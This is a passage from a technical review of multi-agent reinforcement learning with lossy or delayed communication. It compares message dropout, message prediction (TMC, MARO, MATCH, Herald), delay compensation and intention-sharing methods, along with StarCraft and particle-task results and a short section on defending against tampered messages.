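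| Predators | No failures in training | Dropout 0.2 | Dropout 0.5 | Dropout 0.8 | Dropout 0.2 and both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.9 / 1.5 | 70.3 / 68.7 | 65.9 / 66.3 | 72.1 / 71.4 | 134.7 / 138.0 |
| 6 | 138.5 / 3.8 | 84.2 / 79.1 | 78.5 / 72.2 | 73.1 / 76.5 | 131.8 / 122.1 |
| 9 | 83.4 / 5.8 | 77.7 / 21.0 | 68.0 / 49.0 | 19.8 / 21.1 | 78.2 / 83.2 |

With six predators, dropout at 0.2 prevented the collapse under heavy loss but lowered performance on a perfect link by 54 points. The full method avoided most of that drop. With nine predators, the full method was the only one that did well both under heavy loss and on a perfect link, and here its extra terms made the team more robust than dropout alone did.

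The gains were smaller in the other tasks, which had fewer agents. Under heavy loss, the full method scored −128.0 in Simple_Spread, compared with −138.0 for the best dropout rate. In Simple_Reference, the scores were 62.1 and 53.2. In Simple_Adversary, the full method scored −8.8, slightly below dropout at 0.8 (−6.8) and the team trained without messages (−7.8).

### When agents lose too much to learn

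Deleting messages in training makes a code harder to discover. In the example of A and B, a dropout rate of 0.8 cuts the benefit of any small improvement in the code to a fifth. Kim and colleagues found that rates up to 0.5 work well, but their agents sent raw observations and had no code to discover, so the result may not hold for learned messages. The nine predators trained at 0.8 scored only 19.8 even with every message delivered.

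How often a given loss rate disrupts a team also depends on the route messages take. *FCMNet* (Wang, 2022) describes a system in which messages pass through the whole team in several parallel chains, and each agent adds to what it received before passing it on. With eight agents and a 5% loss rate on each link, a chain of seven links is unbroken 70% of the time, but all eight chains are unbroken only 6% of the time. The parallel chains also provide some protection, because they carry overlapping information and a faulty message is diluted among more accurate ones. Wang reports that the system showed some natural resilience to random message loss.

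Agents can have difficulty learning a code even when no messages are lost. In one of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, a hand-designed two-bit sender scored 1.000, while a learned one scored 0.482, no better than silence. If agents have not yet agreed on a code, it makes sense to start with a reliable link and introduce failures gradually.

*UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026) used such a schedule to train a simulated swarm of 25 drones, raising the dropout rate steadily from zero. The swarm completed its mission in 35% of episodes when no links were cut at random and in 62% of episodes when 75% of links were cut. A swarm trained without dropout improved only from 27% to 35%. But both swarms did better with fewer messages, and a simple rule-based controller succeeded every time, so the task is a poor test of whether a team can keep using messages that sometimes fail. The drones shared observations in a fixed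 format, and Jiang did not compare the schedule with a constant dropout rate. Success rates had standard deviations of about 30 percentage points across the five training runs.

Training with too little message loss can also be a problem. In *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (2020), a StarCraft team trained with light message loss won 60% of battles under light loss and 2% under heavy loss.

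Hu and colleagues object that training a team on failing links takes a lot of computation and is unstable. They took agents trained on perfect links and trained them for another 10,000 steps together with networks that predict missing messages. The agents then won at most 1% of battles. This shows that extra training can ruin a working team, but 10,000 steps is only 2–10% of the original training, and the team might have recovered with a longer run.

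Teams also do not always need to train on failing messages. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) cut off all messages between four robots for part of each episode. The robots had trained without any lost messages, yet their success rate fell only gradually as the outages increased. They repeatedly plan several steps ahead, carry out the beginning of the plan and plan again, so they have a recent plan to follow when messages stop and can correct it when messages return.

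### Where the labels come from

The method with two reward terms requires knowing which messages were damaged. This is easy in a simulator, because the program that damages the messages can also label them. After training, the agents no longer need the reward, but the receiver still has to replace damaged messages with zeros, as it did in training.

On a packet link, the receiver can label failed messages by recording which packets its error-detecting code rejects. Without such a check, a message altered by noise looks like any other. The study proposes a trained classifier for this case, but its experiments use channels whose failures are already known from the simulator. Suppose that noise damages 20% of messages, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also rejects 10% of the intact ones. The receiver then rejects 26% of all messages, and about 3% of those it accepts are damaged. The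 agents would need to train with the classifier's mistakes too.

Even a correct label can lead the receiver to discard useful information. The label has only two values, so a slightly noisy message counts as damaged just as pure noise does. A late message may also count as damaged even though most of its content is still true. In the first example of A and B, B scores 0.90 by following bits that the channel flips 10% of the time. If a label marked all of these messages as damaged and B ignored them, B would score 0.5.

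## Estimating missing messages at the receiver

A receiver with memory can often guess what a missing message contained. Its teammates follow fixed policies in an environment with regular rules, so their situation at one step limits their possible situations at the next. In the simplest case, filling gaps this way requires no change to the link or the senders.

How well the receiver can guess missing information depends on how predictably that information changes. In the first example of A and B, the bit changes in 10% of steps, and at a loss rate of 0.2 B scores 0.976 by repeating the last value it received. If the bit changed in 90% of steps, B would score only 0.84 that way, but flipping its guess at every step without a message would bring the score back to 0.976. If the bit changed in half of all steps, B could guess no better than chance. The most useful messages are those whose content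 the receiver could not have predicted, so it can't replace them by guessing when they are lost.

### Holding the last message

*Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* describes TMC, a system in which receivers hold the last message and senders learn to send messages that can safely be held. Each message contains one number for each action open to the receiver. The receiver adds these numbers to its own Q-values and picks the action with the highest total. A sender computes a message at every step but transmits it only if it differs from the last one sent by at least a threshold δ, or if more than w steps have passed since then. The receiver keeps the latest message from each teammate and discards it after w steps without an update. In the StarCraft tests, w was six.

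Training minimises

L = L_TD + λ_s Σ β(mₜ − mₜ′)² − λ_r Σ (Q₁ − Q₂)²,

where L_TD is the usual error in the Q-values, mₜ′ stands for the sender's messages in the previous w steps, and Q₁ and Q₂ are an agent's two highest Q-values. The λs and β are weights. The middle term penalises messages that change quickly. The last term rewards a clear preference between actions, because otherwise even a slightly outdated message can change the decision. Suppose that a receiver's own Q-values are (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) and it holds the message (2.3, 2.8, 0.2). The totals are 2.8, 2.9 and 0.3, so it takes the second action. The sender's current message is (2.4, 2.7, 0.2), too similar to transmit, but it would have made the first action best.

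To simulate message loss realistically, the study sent packets between two small computers through a busy Wi-Fi access point and fitted a model of bursty loss to the results. The average loss rates were 1.5%, 8.2% and 15.6%. TMC was trained without message loss, yet it had the best overall results at all three rates. Two rival systems, which replaced lost messages with zeros, won no battles at the highest rate. TMC also earned more reward than its rivals in two grid tasks where obstacles blocked both messages and movement.

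The study explains this by comparing lost messages with the last ones delivered. With the penalty on change, 65% of lost messages were within 0.1 of the last one delivered, rising to 93% for those sent within six steps of it. But the senders in this check transmitted at every step. Under TMC's rule, they transmit mainly when the message has changed, so a lost message usually contains new information. Suppose a message arrives at step 0 and the sender transmits a changed one at step 3, which is lost. The receiver acts on the outdated message up to step 6 and has none from step 7 to step 9. The sender doesn't know about the loss, so it next transmits at step 10 unless the message changes again before then.

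Such a short memory is inadequate at much higher loss rates. At a loss rate of 0.9, a receiver that discards messages after six steps would have no message from a given teammate 48% of the time, even if the teammate transmitted at every step.

### Predicting what teammates observe

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the held message with a prediction. By "hybrid execution" they mean that a team must cope with any level of communication, from silence to perfect links, without knowing the level in advance. A matrix C holds the probability that each agent receives each teammate's observation, and the team maximises

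J(π) = E_C[ J(π; C) ],

its expected return averaged over the matrices it may face.

In their system, MARO, agents share raw observations, and the policies train on complete sets of them. Alongside the policies, a recurrent network, which has a memory h, learns to predict the change Δ in each agent's observation, so that the next observation is oₜ₊₁ = oₜ + Δₜ. For each agent it outputs a normal distribution over possible changes. Training minimises

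−Σᵢ log p(Δⁱ | o, h),

which penalises the network for giving a low probability to what actually happened.

After training, each agent runs its own copy of the predictor. When an observation doesn't arrive, the agent substitutes the prediction in the policy's input and in the predictor's next input. During a long gap, the agent therefore makes predictions from earlier predictions, and errors can build up. Santos and colleagues assume that every observation arrives at the first step, so all agents start with correct information.

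They tested six tasks with four learning algorithms, training each combination three times and drawing the loss rate at random between 0 and 1. MARO did at least as well as every alternative in 22 of the 24 combinations. The table shows average returns with QMIX, an algorithm that merges the agents' value estimates into a joint one. The dropout team also received flags that marked missing observations.

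| Task | Trained on own observations only | Zeros for missing observations | Message dropout with flags | MARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakerListener | −24.9 | −40.5 | −25.2 | −25.1 |
| HearSee | −62.2 | −67.4 | −29.1 | −28.8 |
| SpreadXY-2 | −177.8 | −201.2 | −154.5 | −145.7 |
| SpreadXY-4 | −1132.6 | −1146.4 | −1014.0 | −850.0 |
| SpreadBlindfold | −416.1 | −407.3 | −398.3 | −382.3 |
| Level-based foraging | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

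The advantage over dropout was largest in SpreadXY-4, where some agents sense only horizontal positions and others only vertical ones. Positions and velocities change smoothly, which makes them easier to predict. Santos and colleagues designed this task and three of the others because in several standard tasks agents gained nothing from sharing observations, even when communication was perfect.

In level-based foraging, where two agents must collect food together, MARO did worse than a team trained without any messages. Santos and colleagues suggest this was because its policies had always trained on real observations and never had to rely almost entirely on predictions. When they replaced observations with predictions during training, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.60 with QMIX and from 0.35 to 0.52 with another algorithm, about as good as dropout in both cases. The change lowered returns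 in some other combinations, so they recommend deciding for each task whether to train this way.

### A central hub

Ding, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Spatiotemporal Information Hub*, move the estimation from the agents to a central hub. In their system, MATCH, each agent sends the hub a list of the objects it can see, with their relative positions and other features. The hub merges different views of the same object. A Transformer, a network that uses attention to relate the items in a sequence, then uses the new reports and the hub's own recent reconstructions to fill in what is missing. Training reduces the squared error between its reconstructions and the true state. Each agent also sends a query based on its history, and the hub replies with a summary that gives more weight to relevant and nearby objects.

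Agents that share one reconstruction are less likely to act on conflicting information than agents that each guess separately. But an agent's query and the hub's reply both have to arrive. If each is lost with probability 0.156, the highest average rate in the TMC tests, both get through 71% of the time. Ding and colleagues describe how the hub makes up for missing reports, but not what an agent does when a reply is missing, except that it acts on its own observations if the whole hub fails.

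In tests on two StarCraft maps, MATCH's win rate hardly fell under light, medium or heavy loss and stayed well above that of four other systems, including TMC. The paper gives no loss rates for the three levels. In a separate test, giving agents the true state instead of the hub's reconstruction made little difference, so the reconstruction must have contained most of what the agents needed.

### Adding a predictor to a finished team

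MARO and MATCH train their predictors together with the team. Hu and colleagues instead designed Herald to protect a team already trained on perfect links. Herald runs at each receiver and leaves the team's networks unchanged. It does not alter messages that arrive, so the team behaves exactly as before on a perfect link.

Each message in this team contains the sender's last action and its latent state, a summary of its situation made up of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Each agent combines the messages with a Transformer and chooses its action based on the result and its own observation.

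Herald keeps a gap counter for every incoming link:

gₜ = 0 if the message arrives, and gₜ₋₁ + 1 if it does not.

An encoder produces a vector from the message, the gap, the sender's identity and a flag that marks whether the message arrived. If the message is missing, the encoder uses a learned placeholder. The flag and the gap prevent the problem described earlier, in which agents treated rows of zeros as real messages.

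A tracker then combines the vectors from all senders with what it remembers from earlier steps. It uses Mamba-3, a type of recurrent network whose memory is a matrix M of fixed size:

Mₜ = λₜMₜ₋₁ + ω₋Vₜ₋₁Kₜ₋₁ᵀ + ω₊VₜKₜᵀ

V is the content of new evidence, K determines where in the memory it goes, and ω₋ and ω₊ weight the evidence from the previous and the current step. At every step, the network computes a new λ, the share of the old memory to keep. After ten steps, 60% of a piece of evidence remains if λ stays at 0.95, but only 0.1% if it stays at 0.5. The directions K also rotate over time, so the memory can follow oscillations and record how old each piece of evidence is.

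For each missing message, a predictor combines the tracker's output with the messages that did arrive. For example, if one marine reports that it is under fire, that may help predict what the marine next to it would have sent. The predictor outputs a probability for every possible value of each of the 32 variables and for every action. These probabilities replace the missing message, which preserves the uncertainty of the prediction.

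The predictor also outputs a confidence score c between 0 and 1, which limits the influence of the guess. The receiver's Transformer gives each message j a relevance score sⱼ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Herald adds log cⱼ to the score of a predicted message:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ + bⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ + bₖ), with bⱼ = log cⱼ for a predicted message and 0 for a real one

This is the same as multiplying the predicted message's weight by c before the weights are rescaled. Suppose an agent has its own message, one from a teammate and one predicted message, all equally relevant. With c = 1, each has a weight of 1/3. With c = 0.25, each real message has a weight of 0.44 and the predicted one has 0.11. As c approaches zero, the effect approaches that of leaving the missing message out.

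### Why the predictor trains in two stages

In the first stage, Hu and colleagues recorded 240 battles with perfect communication and then deleted messages from the recordings. Herald learned to restore them by minimising

L = L_rec + L_dev + 0.1 L_cfd

L_rec measures how far the predicted probabilities are from those the sender's network produced. L_dev measures how much the guesses change the output of the receiver's Transformer, since errors in some variables may matter more than in others. L_cfd trains the confidence score towards exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the error of the individual guess. A perfect guess should get a confidence of 1, and a guess with an error of 1.4 should get about 0.25.

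These recordings show only what the team does when every message arrives. In use, an imperfect guess can make an agent move differently, which takes the team into situations that the recordings don't contain. The agent's teammates then send messages that Herald has not learned to predict, so Herald's guesses get worse and the team moves even further from the recorded situations. Message dropout has a similar weakness when it deletes messages only from stored experience.

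In the second stage, the team therefore fights another 240 battles in which messages fail and Herald fills the gaps. The simulator provides the correct answers in these new situations too. A quarter of each training batch comes from the old recordings so that Herald doesn't forget what it learned from them. Hu and colleagues put this stage second because an untrained Herald would produce arbitrary messages, and the team would lose too quickly to provide useful examples.

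### Results at 90% loss

Hu and colleagues tested each method on the same 1,000 battles per scenario. The table shows win rates with 90% of messages lost. The last two rows are averages over the five scenarios, and the final row shows the benefit kept, measured as in the earlier discussion of damage.

| Scenario | Herald | MATCH | MARO | Last message held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 79.2% | 75.8% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
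| 3s_vs_3z | 91.6% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 74.0% |
| 2s3z | 79.3% | 73.6% | 51.2% | 61.4% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 30.1% | 15.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| corridor | 52.5% | 41.7% | 41.6% | 16.5% |
| Share of ideal win rate | 92.1% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 55.7% |
| Share of benefit kept | 89% | 62% | 42% | 29% |

Leaving out the lost messages preserved 60.1% of the ideal win rate and 38% of the benefit. Herald did better in every scenario, and its lead was largest in corridor, where agents most need to coordinate. It recovered least in 5m_vs_6m, where it still kept three-quarters of the benefit. The margin of error on a single win rate is at most about three percentage points, so chance variation between battles can't explain most of Herald's advantage. Hu and colleagues trained only one base team per scenario, so the advantage could be larger or smaller with another team.

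The comparison put MATCH and MARO at a disadvantage. Hu and colleagues kept the central ideas of both systems but trained only the predictors, on top of the same frozen team. Both systems normally train their policies and predictors together, and MATCH normally has a hub. The comparison therefore shows which predictor works best when added to a finished team, not which complete system is best. It also doesn't include a team trained with message dropout.

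Holding the last message did worse on average than leaving lost messages out, even though it gives the agent more information. At 90% loss, the last message received from a teammate is nine steps old on average. In a battle, the teammate may have moved, changed target or died by then, but the Transformer still gives its old message the same weight as a new one. Leaving lost messages out keeps that weight for current messages. The bit that changes in 90% of steps shows the same problem. A value that is one step old is wrong nine times out of ten, so B would do better to guess at random.

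Holding did slightly better than omission in 8m and corridor, about the same in 2s3z, and worse in the other two scenarios. In 5m_vs_6m it won 0.5% of battles, fewer than the same team won without communicating. Five marines facing six probably have to time their shots and retreats closely, so outdated information is harmful. TMC avoids some of this harm because its messages change slowly and expire. Hu and colleagues set no expiry on held messages, and their training gave the team no reason to keep its messages stable.

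Predicting missing messages can also hurt performance. The base team already had a network that predicted each agent's next latent state, which it used during training to practise on imagined battles. When Hu and colleagues used this network to fill the gaps, the team kept only 32% of its ideal win rate and did worse than with no messages in four of the five scenarios. The network doesn't use the messages that arrive from other teammates to correct its predictions, and it doesn't give them confidence scores. Either could explain the difference from Herald, but the experiment doesn't test them separately.

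### Which parts matter, and what they cost

Hu and colleagues removed Herald's components one at a time in corridor. The win rate fell by 5.2 points without the reconstruction term L_rec, by 5.0 without the second stage, and by 0.1 without the learned placeholder. Removing the confidence term, the deviation term or the reuse of old recordings caused drops between these values. With 1,000 battles per version, differences below about four points could be due to chance. Adding either another round of training like the second stage or more reinforcement learning slightly lowered the win rate.

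They also compared a Transformer, Mamba-3 and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), an older type of recurrent network, as trackers with about three million parameters each. The Transformer, which looked back over the last 128 steps, won most often, at 53.4%, less than a point above Herald's result in the main test. But once its window was full, it needed 2.42 billion arithmetic operations per step, about 20 times as many as Mamba-3 and 22 times as many as the GRU. The GRU won less often than Mamba-3, and making the Mamba-3 tracker larger brought no significant gain. A recurrent network is more practical for a small robot that has to run the tracker at every step.

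### When someone alters the messages

All these methods assume that nobody has tampered with the messages that arrive. Random errors partly cancel out when messages are averaged. If nine teammates report the position of the same object, each with an independent error of about one metre, the average is off by about a third of a metre. But an attacker who controls one report can shift the average by any amount, at the time and in the direction that do the most damage. A team's score under random noise therefore doesn't show how safe it is from tampering.

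*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) offers a guarantee when an attacker alters fewer than half of an agent's incoming messages. The agent trains to act on random subsets of k messages. When deployed, it computes an action for every such subset and takes the majority choice, or the median if actions are continuous. With nine teammates and k = 2, there are 36 pairs of messages. If two messages are false, 21 pairs are still clean, so the median must lie within the range of actions computed from clean pairs. With three false messages, only 15 pairs are clean and the guarantee no longer holds, although k = 1 would allow up to four. For a majority vote, the winning action must also have more votes than the pairs with false messages could supply. The method requires 36 runs of the policy per step in this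 example, and decisions are based on less information. The guarantee also doesn't cover slight noise on all nine messages, or a link so lossy that few honest messages arrive.

Herald's defence relies on history instead of a majority. Before Herald accepts a message, a verifier predicts what the sender should be reporting and measures how far the message departs from that prediction, allowing for the prediction's uncertainty. It then checks the message against others that have just arrived, giving less weight to those it trusts less. Herald treats rejected messages as lost and predicts their content. Hu and colleagues tested three attacks in corridor at 90% loss: changing 10 to 30 of a message's 33 fields, resending old messages, and making changes calculated from full knowledge of the receiver's networks. The calculated changes did the most harm and the old messages the least. With a separate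 verifier trained for each type of attack, screening generally restored much of the lost performance. But when the attacker changed only ten fields at random, the team could win more often without screening than with it, and even more often than with no attack. The false messages still had 23 true fields and always arrived, while 90% of the real ones were lost.

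## Acting on messages that arrive late

The value of a late message depends on how much has changed since the moment it describes and on what the receiver has to decide. A scout's report of a landmark's position is as useful after ten steps as after one, but a late report of a moving enemy's position may lead a teammate to shoot at an empty spot. In the first example of A and B, B scores 0.66 with a reading five steps old, compared with 1 with a fresh reading and 0.5 with no message.

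An agent can wait for a message before it acts if the delay is shorter than one decision step. When the delay lasts several steps, the agent has to act with old information, which it can correct, give less weight or ignore.

### Waiting within a step

An agent that waits for messages reacts later. Suppose that a message is worth 1 point, each full step of waiting subtracts 1 point, and delays are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 steps. If the mean delay is 0.3 steps, an agent that waits half a step receives 98% of messages and gains 0.48 points on average. If the mean delay is 0.8 steps, the same agent receives almost no messages and loses about 0.5 points on average. Even if it waited the full step, it would lose slightly more than it gained, so it should act at once.

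A fixed waiting time therefore suits only some links. *DACOM* (Yuan, Chung and colleagues, 2022) lets each agent learn how long to wait. The agent's input includes its observation and the recent delays on its links. The agent sends its own message and uses a network called TimeNet to set a timer. When the timer runs out, the agent combines the messages that have arrived with the latest stored messages from the remaining teammates, then acts. If the timer is set to zero, the agent uses only stored messages.

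DACOM treats the waiting time as part of the action. During training, a central critic estimates the return from all observations, link delays, actions and waiting times. Waiting time is a continuous number, so the critic's gradient shows TimeNet whether a slightly longer wait would have raised the return. Yuan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error of a value estimate that ignores delay:

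Σ E[V_h(m)] P(l ≥ d) + E[V_d],

where V_h is the gain from a message m, l is the delay on its link, d is the waiting time and V_d is the cost of waiting. The first term shrinks as agents wait longer and the second grows. A message that passes through a central hub makes two trips, which is why DACOM uses direct links.

The tests gave agents unequal views, so some had much to learn from others. In a navigation task with six agents, two saw no landmarks or teammates, while one saw all its teammates and five landmarks. When delays averaged 30% of a step, DACOM earned more reward than the methods it was compared with, both in this task and in a chase task. Yuan and colleagues varied the mean delay in the chase task from 10% to 90% of a step. Above 70%, DACOM did about as well as a team without communication, much as in the example with a mean delay of 0.8. Fixed timers also prevented the worst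 losses at long delays, but when delays were around 10%, one system did worse with a timer than without one.

DACOM brought little improvement in the StarCraft scenarios 3m and 8m. The marines tend to huddle together, which shortens the delays between them and left TimeNet little to manage. Yuan and colleagues also expect no advantage when agents are already well informed or when a slow reaction does no harm.

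### Bringing old observations up to date

Delays of several steps affect how the whole team moves. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes systems in which an agent's next state depends on its own current state and on a neighbour's state several steps earlier. Two robots that each steer away from the other's old position may both turn too far and then overcorrect.

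*Rainbow Delay Compensation* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies delayed observations rather than delayed messages. An observation has a fixed meaning, such as an enemy's position, and only the receiver can correct it for the delay. With a message, the sender can also choose the content with the delay in mind, and the receiver can choose not to request it.

In Fu and colleagues' model, each part of an observation has its own age. An agent may know where an enemy was one step ago and where a teammate was four steps ago, while its knowledge of itself is current. A network called a compensator estimates the current observation from recent observations, actions and the ages of the parts. It has two versions, Flash and Echo. Flash corrects the whole observation in one pass. Echo moves it forward one step at a time and stops changing each part once that part is up to date, so a part three steps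 old gets three corrections. For a delay of six steps, Echo took about 0.02 seconds and Flash 0.004.

Three changes to training support the compensator. The critic sees the true current state. The agents may start with current observations and receive corrected ones more and more often. A teacher team trained on delays of one to three steps guides the agents' decisions. A teacher trained without delay didn't work, probably because its decisions depended on information the agents didn't have.

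The table shows StarCraft win rates. The team in the second and third columns trained without delay, and the other teams trained with random delays of up to six steps. "Training changes only" means a critic given the true state and a gradual start, but no compensator or teacher.

| Scenario | No delay | Same team, delay 2 | Training changes only, delay 2 | Training changes only, delay 8 | Echo with teacher, delay 2 | Echo with teacher, delay 8 |
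|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 99.7% | 64.6% | 96.8% | 4.5% | 99.8% | 80.0% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 84.8% | 0.0% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 85.2% | 51.8% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 92.0% | 0.5% | 70.6% | 0.3% | 89.3% | 6.2% |

A delay of two steps cut one team's win rate from 84.8% to zero. The training changes alone brought it back to 80.2%, so most of the loss came from unfamiliar input rather than missing information. At a delay of eight steps, correcting the observations helped more than the training changes did, though not in every scenario. In 3s_vs_5z, agents that had only the gradual start, without the improved critic or a compensator, won 88.4% of their battles at that delay, more than Echo did.

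Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Decoupled Delay Compensation*, correct late information for a team that has already finished training. Their method needs time stamps and has to receive each sender's packets in order. A recurrent network learns from recordings without delay how a teammate's state x changes:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + GRU(xₜ, hₜ),

where h is the network's memory. When a packet arrives, a Kalman filter merges its content with the network's prediction for the time at which the sender sent it. The filter gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If the prediction is 10 metres with a variance of 1, and the packet reports 12 metres with a variance of 3, the merged estimate is 10.5. The network then predicts forward to the present. It saves the merged estimate as the starting point for the next packet, so errors from the forward prediction don't build up.

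The results were comparable to those of Fu and colleagues in two particle tasks, without retraining the team. Correction helped most with a simulated two-legged walker, which failed at very short delays without it. When observations had no noise, the filter did no better than the recurrent network alone. At noise levels of 10% and 20%, the filter clearly helped the walker but gave little or no gain in three other tasks.

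### Sending intentions

Song, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that existing systems could do worse with late messages than with none. In *CoDe*, they have agents send their plans, because an agent's plan may stay the same while its position changes at every step. Earlier systems handled only simple delays. For example, Wittner describes a system by Ikeda and colleagues that collects messages in a recurrent network, but only with a fixed delay.

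Each message in CoDe contains an intention vector e, a summary h of what the sender has observed, and the time of sending. One term in the training loss trains a network to predict the sender's next few actions from e, so that e describes what the sender is about to do. A second term makes intentions at neighbouring steps similar, so that a late vector is still roughly right. Removing these two terms clearly reduced performance when messages were delayed, but made little difference when they were not.

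The receiver compares its own intention with each sender's and gives more weight to related ones. It then reduces the weight αⱼ of message j according to the message's age Δt:

α̂ⱼ = αⱼ γ_Tᐞᵗ, where ᐞᵗ stands for the age Δt and γ_T is a factor below 1.

With γ_T = 0.9, two equally relevant messages that are one and five steps old have weights of 0.45 and 0.30. The agents train without delay, so the factor that discounts older messages is always 1 during training.

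Song and colleagues tested CoDe on six StarCraft maps. Its average win rate was 63.8% when every message took exactly three steps and 66.5% when delays varied around a mean of three. They suggest that a fixed delay reduces all weights equally, so agents pay less attention to their teammates. Varying delays also tend to provide fresher information, because a quick message can overtake a slow one and the receiver keeps the newest. If each message takes one or five steps with equal probability, the newest message received is on average 1.9 steps old, compared with three under a fixed three-step delay.

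Comparing intentions contributed more than the age factor. On the map 1o_10b_vs_1r with a mean delay of three, the full system won 62.1% of battles, compared with 58.5% without the age factor and 35.6% without the comparison of intentions. The order was the same on two other maps, though the differences were smaller.

CoDe's largest lead over its rivals is weak evidence that it handles delay better. On 2s3z_vs_1ul, with delays around five steps, it won 88.0% of games and the next best system won 21.8%. But this map is one of three that Song and colleagues designed, and most rivals did badly on those maps even without delay. On the older map 1o_10b_vs_1r, CoDe led by only 54.1% to 50.8% at the same delay. Song and colleagues acknowledge that CoDe struggles with more severe delays because it predicts only a limited number of future actions.

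### Better than silence, worse than a fresh message

Weighting by age treats all messages of the same age alike, even if one is about a landmark and another is about a moving enemy. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, instead estimate how much each message is worth to its receiver.

Their model adds the messages in transit to the state, as planners for delayed communication can also do. If sₜ is the state of the environment and Bₜ holds the messages sent but not yet used, the pair (sₜ, Bₜ), together with the agents' actions and messages, is enough to predict the next step. Without Bₜ, the same sₜ could lead to different results depending on which messages were about to arrive. The agents see neither the contents of Bₜ nor the delays, but the larger state allows the value of an action to be defined in the usual way.

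Gao and colleagues then compare a late message with two alternatives. The gain of messages from agent j to agent i is

V_g = Q⁽⁺ʲ⁾ − Q⁽⁰⁾,

the expected return when i can use only j's messages minus the expected return when it gets none. The delay cost measures how differently the receiver would act if it had the sender's current information:

V_c = D_KL( π̃(m_timely) ‖ π̃(m_late) )

Here π̃ is a distribution over the receiver's actions, computed from a critic's value estimates. If a fresh message would lead to a choice between two actions with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the late one leads to 60% and 40%, the cost is 0.09 nats. The final score is

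c = V_g − λV_c,

and the default λ puts gains and costs on the same scale.

For A and B, both the gain and the cost can be measured in points. At a delay of two steps, B scores 0.82, which is 0.32 above silence and 0.18 below a fresh message, so with λ = 1, c is 0.14. At five steps, the gain is 0.16 and the cost is 0.34, so c is −0.17. B would then not ask for the message, even though asking carries no penalty and the message would still help. B can't choose a fresh message, so comparing a late one with it shouldn't affect the decision. But on the map 1o_2r_vs_4r, teams did worse when Gao and colleagues removed the cost term. Perhaps a high cost is a useful warning when the estimate of the gain is unreliable.

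That estimate is doubtful because, in training, the critic learns to predict the return with and without the message from the same rewards and the same later actions. The difference between the two predictions therefore shows what the message reveals about the return, not what the receiver could gain by acting on it. If a teammate reports that it is about to lose its fight, the predicted return falls and the estimated gain is negative, although the warning may be valuable. If both predictions are accurate, good and bad news cancel out and the average estimated gain is zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate differs from the gain they define. As a check, they compared the sign of the score with a second critic's assessment of each message, and the two agreed for 79% and 82% of messages in two tasks. But the second critic also kept the actions fixed, so the check can't show whether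 the estimate reflects the gain from acting on a message.

### Asking, predicting and weighting

The scores need information that only the simulator has, so Gao and colleagues train a network to predict them from what an agent knows. Their system, CDCMA, then works in this order at every step:

1. Each agent predicts a score for every teammate and requests a message from those with a positive score.
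2. Each teammate that receives a request predicts its own next H observations, and encodes them together with its history in one message for everyone who asked.
3. Each agent combines the messages that arrive in this step, most of which it requested earlier, and acts.

To predict its next observation, the sender first guesses what its teammates will do (â) and then estimates the change:

ôₜ₊₁ = oₜ + f(eₜ, m, â),

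where e summarises its own past and m stands for the messages it has received. It repeats this H times. The sender doesn't know how long its message will take, so with H = 5 and delays of up to five steps, the message covers every moment at which it could arrive.

The receiver weights each message by its relevance and by the score c̄ predicted at the time of the request:

αⱼ = c̄ⱼ exp(β q·kⱼ) / Σₗ c̄ₗ exp(β q·kₗ)

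The vector q describes what the receiver needs, kⱼ describes what message j offers, and β controls how strongly relevance counts. If two messages are equally relevant and have scores of 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. These weights always add up to 1, whereas CoDe's shrink as messages get older. They also can't reflect a message's actual delay, because the agent sets the score before the message is sent.

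The model assumes that every message eventually arrives and that requests arrive instantly. If requests took as long as messages, the content would be no older on arrival, but the agent would have asked for it twice as long ago.

### Results under the longest delays

Gao and colleagues tested delays of one to five steps at four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, about half of all messages take four steps and nearly all the others take three or five. The table shows average results over four training runs at this level. TGCNet and T2MAC are designed for instant messages. CoDe is a reimplementation, and DACOM runs without TimeNet, which can't help with delays longer than a step.

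| Task | CDCMA | TGCNet | T2MAC | CoDe | DACOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation (reward) | −1.89 | −2.56 | −2.53 | −4.42 | −3.00 |
| Predator Prey (reward) | −0.97 | −1.75 | −1.66 | −1.85 | −2.01 |
| 1o_2r_vs_4r (wins) | 63.3% | 49.2% | 20.3% | 24.2% | 38.3% |
| 1o_10b_vs_1r (wins) | 73.4% | 44.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 22.7% |

In 1o_10b_vs_1r, ten Banelings, which attack by exploding, depend on a flying scout to find a single enemy. CDCMA leads TGCNet there by 29 points, about five times the standard error of that difference. Its 14-point lead in 1o_2r_vs_4r is about twice its standard error, so it is much less certain.

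CDCMA already led TGCNet at the easiest level, by 26 points in 1o_10b_vs_1r and 24 points in 1o_2r_vs_4r, so part of its advantage does not come from handling long delays. From the easiest to the hardest level, CDCMA lost 19 points in the first map and TGCNet lost 22. In the second, CDCMA lost 24 points and TGCNet lost 14. The best evidence that CDCMA copes well with delay comes from another map, MMM2, which Gao and colleagues also tested without delay. CDCMA's win rate there fell from 89.1% without delay to 82.0% at the hardest level, while TGCNet's fell from 84.4% to 58.6%.

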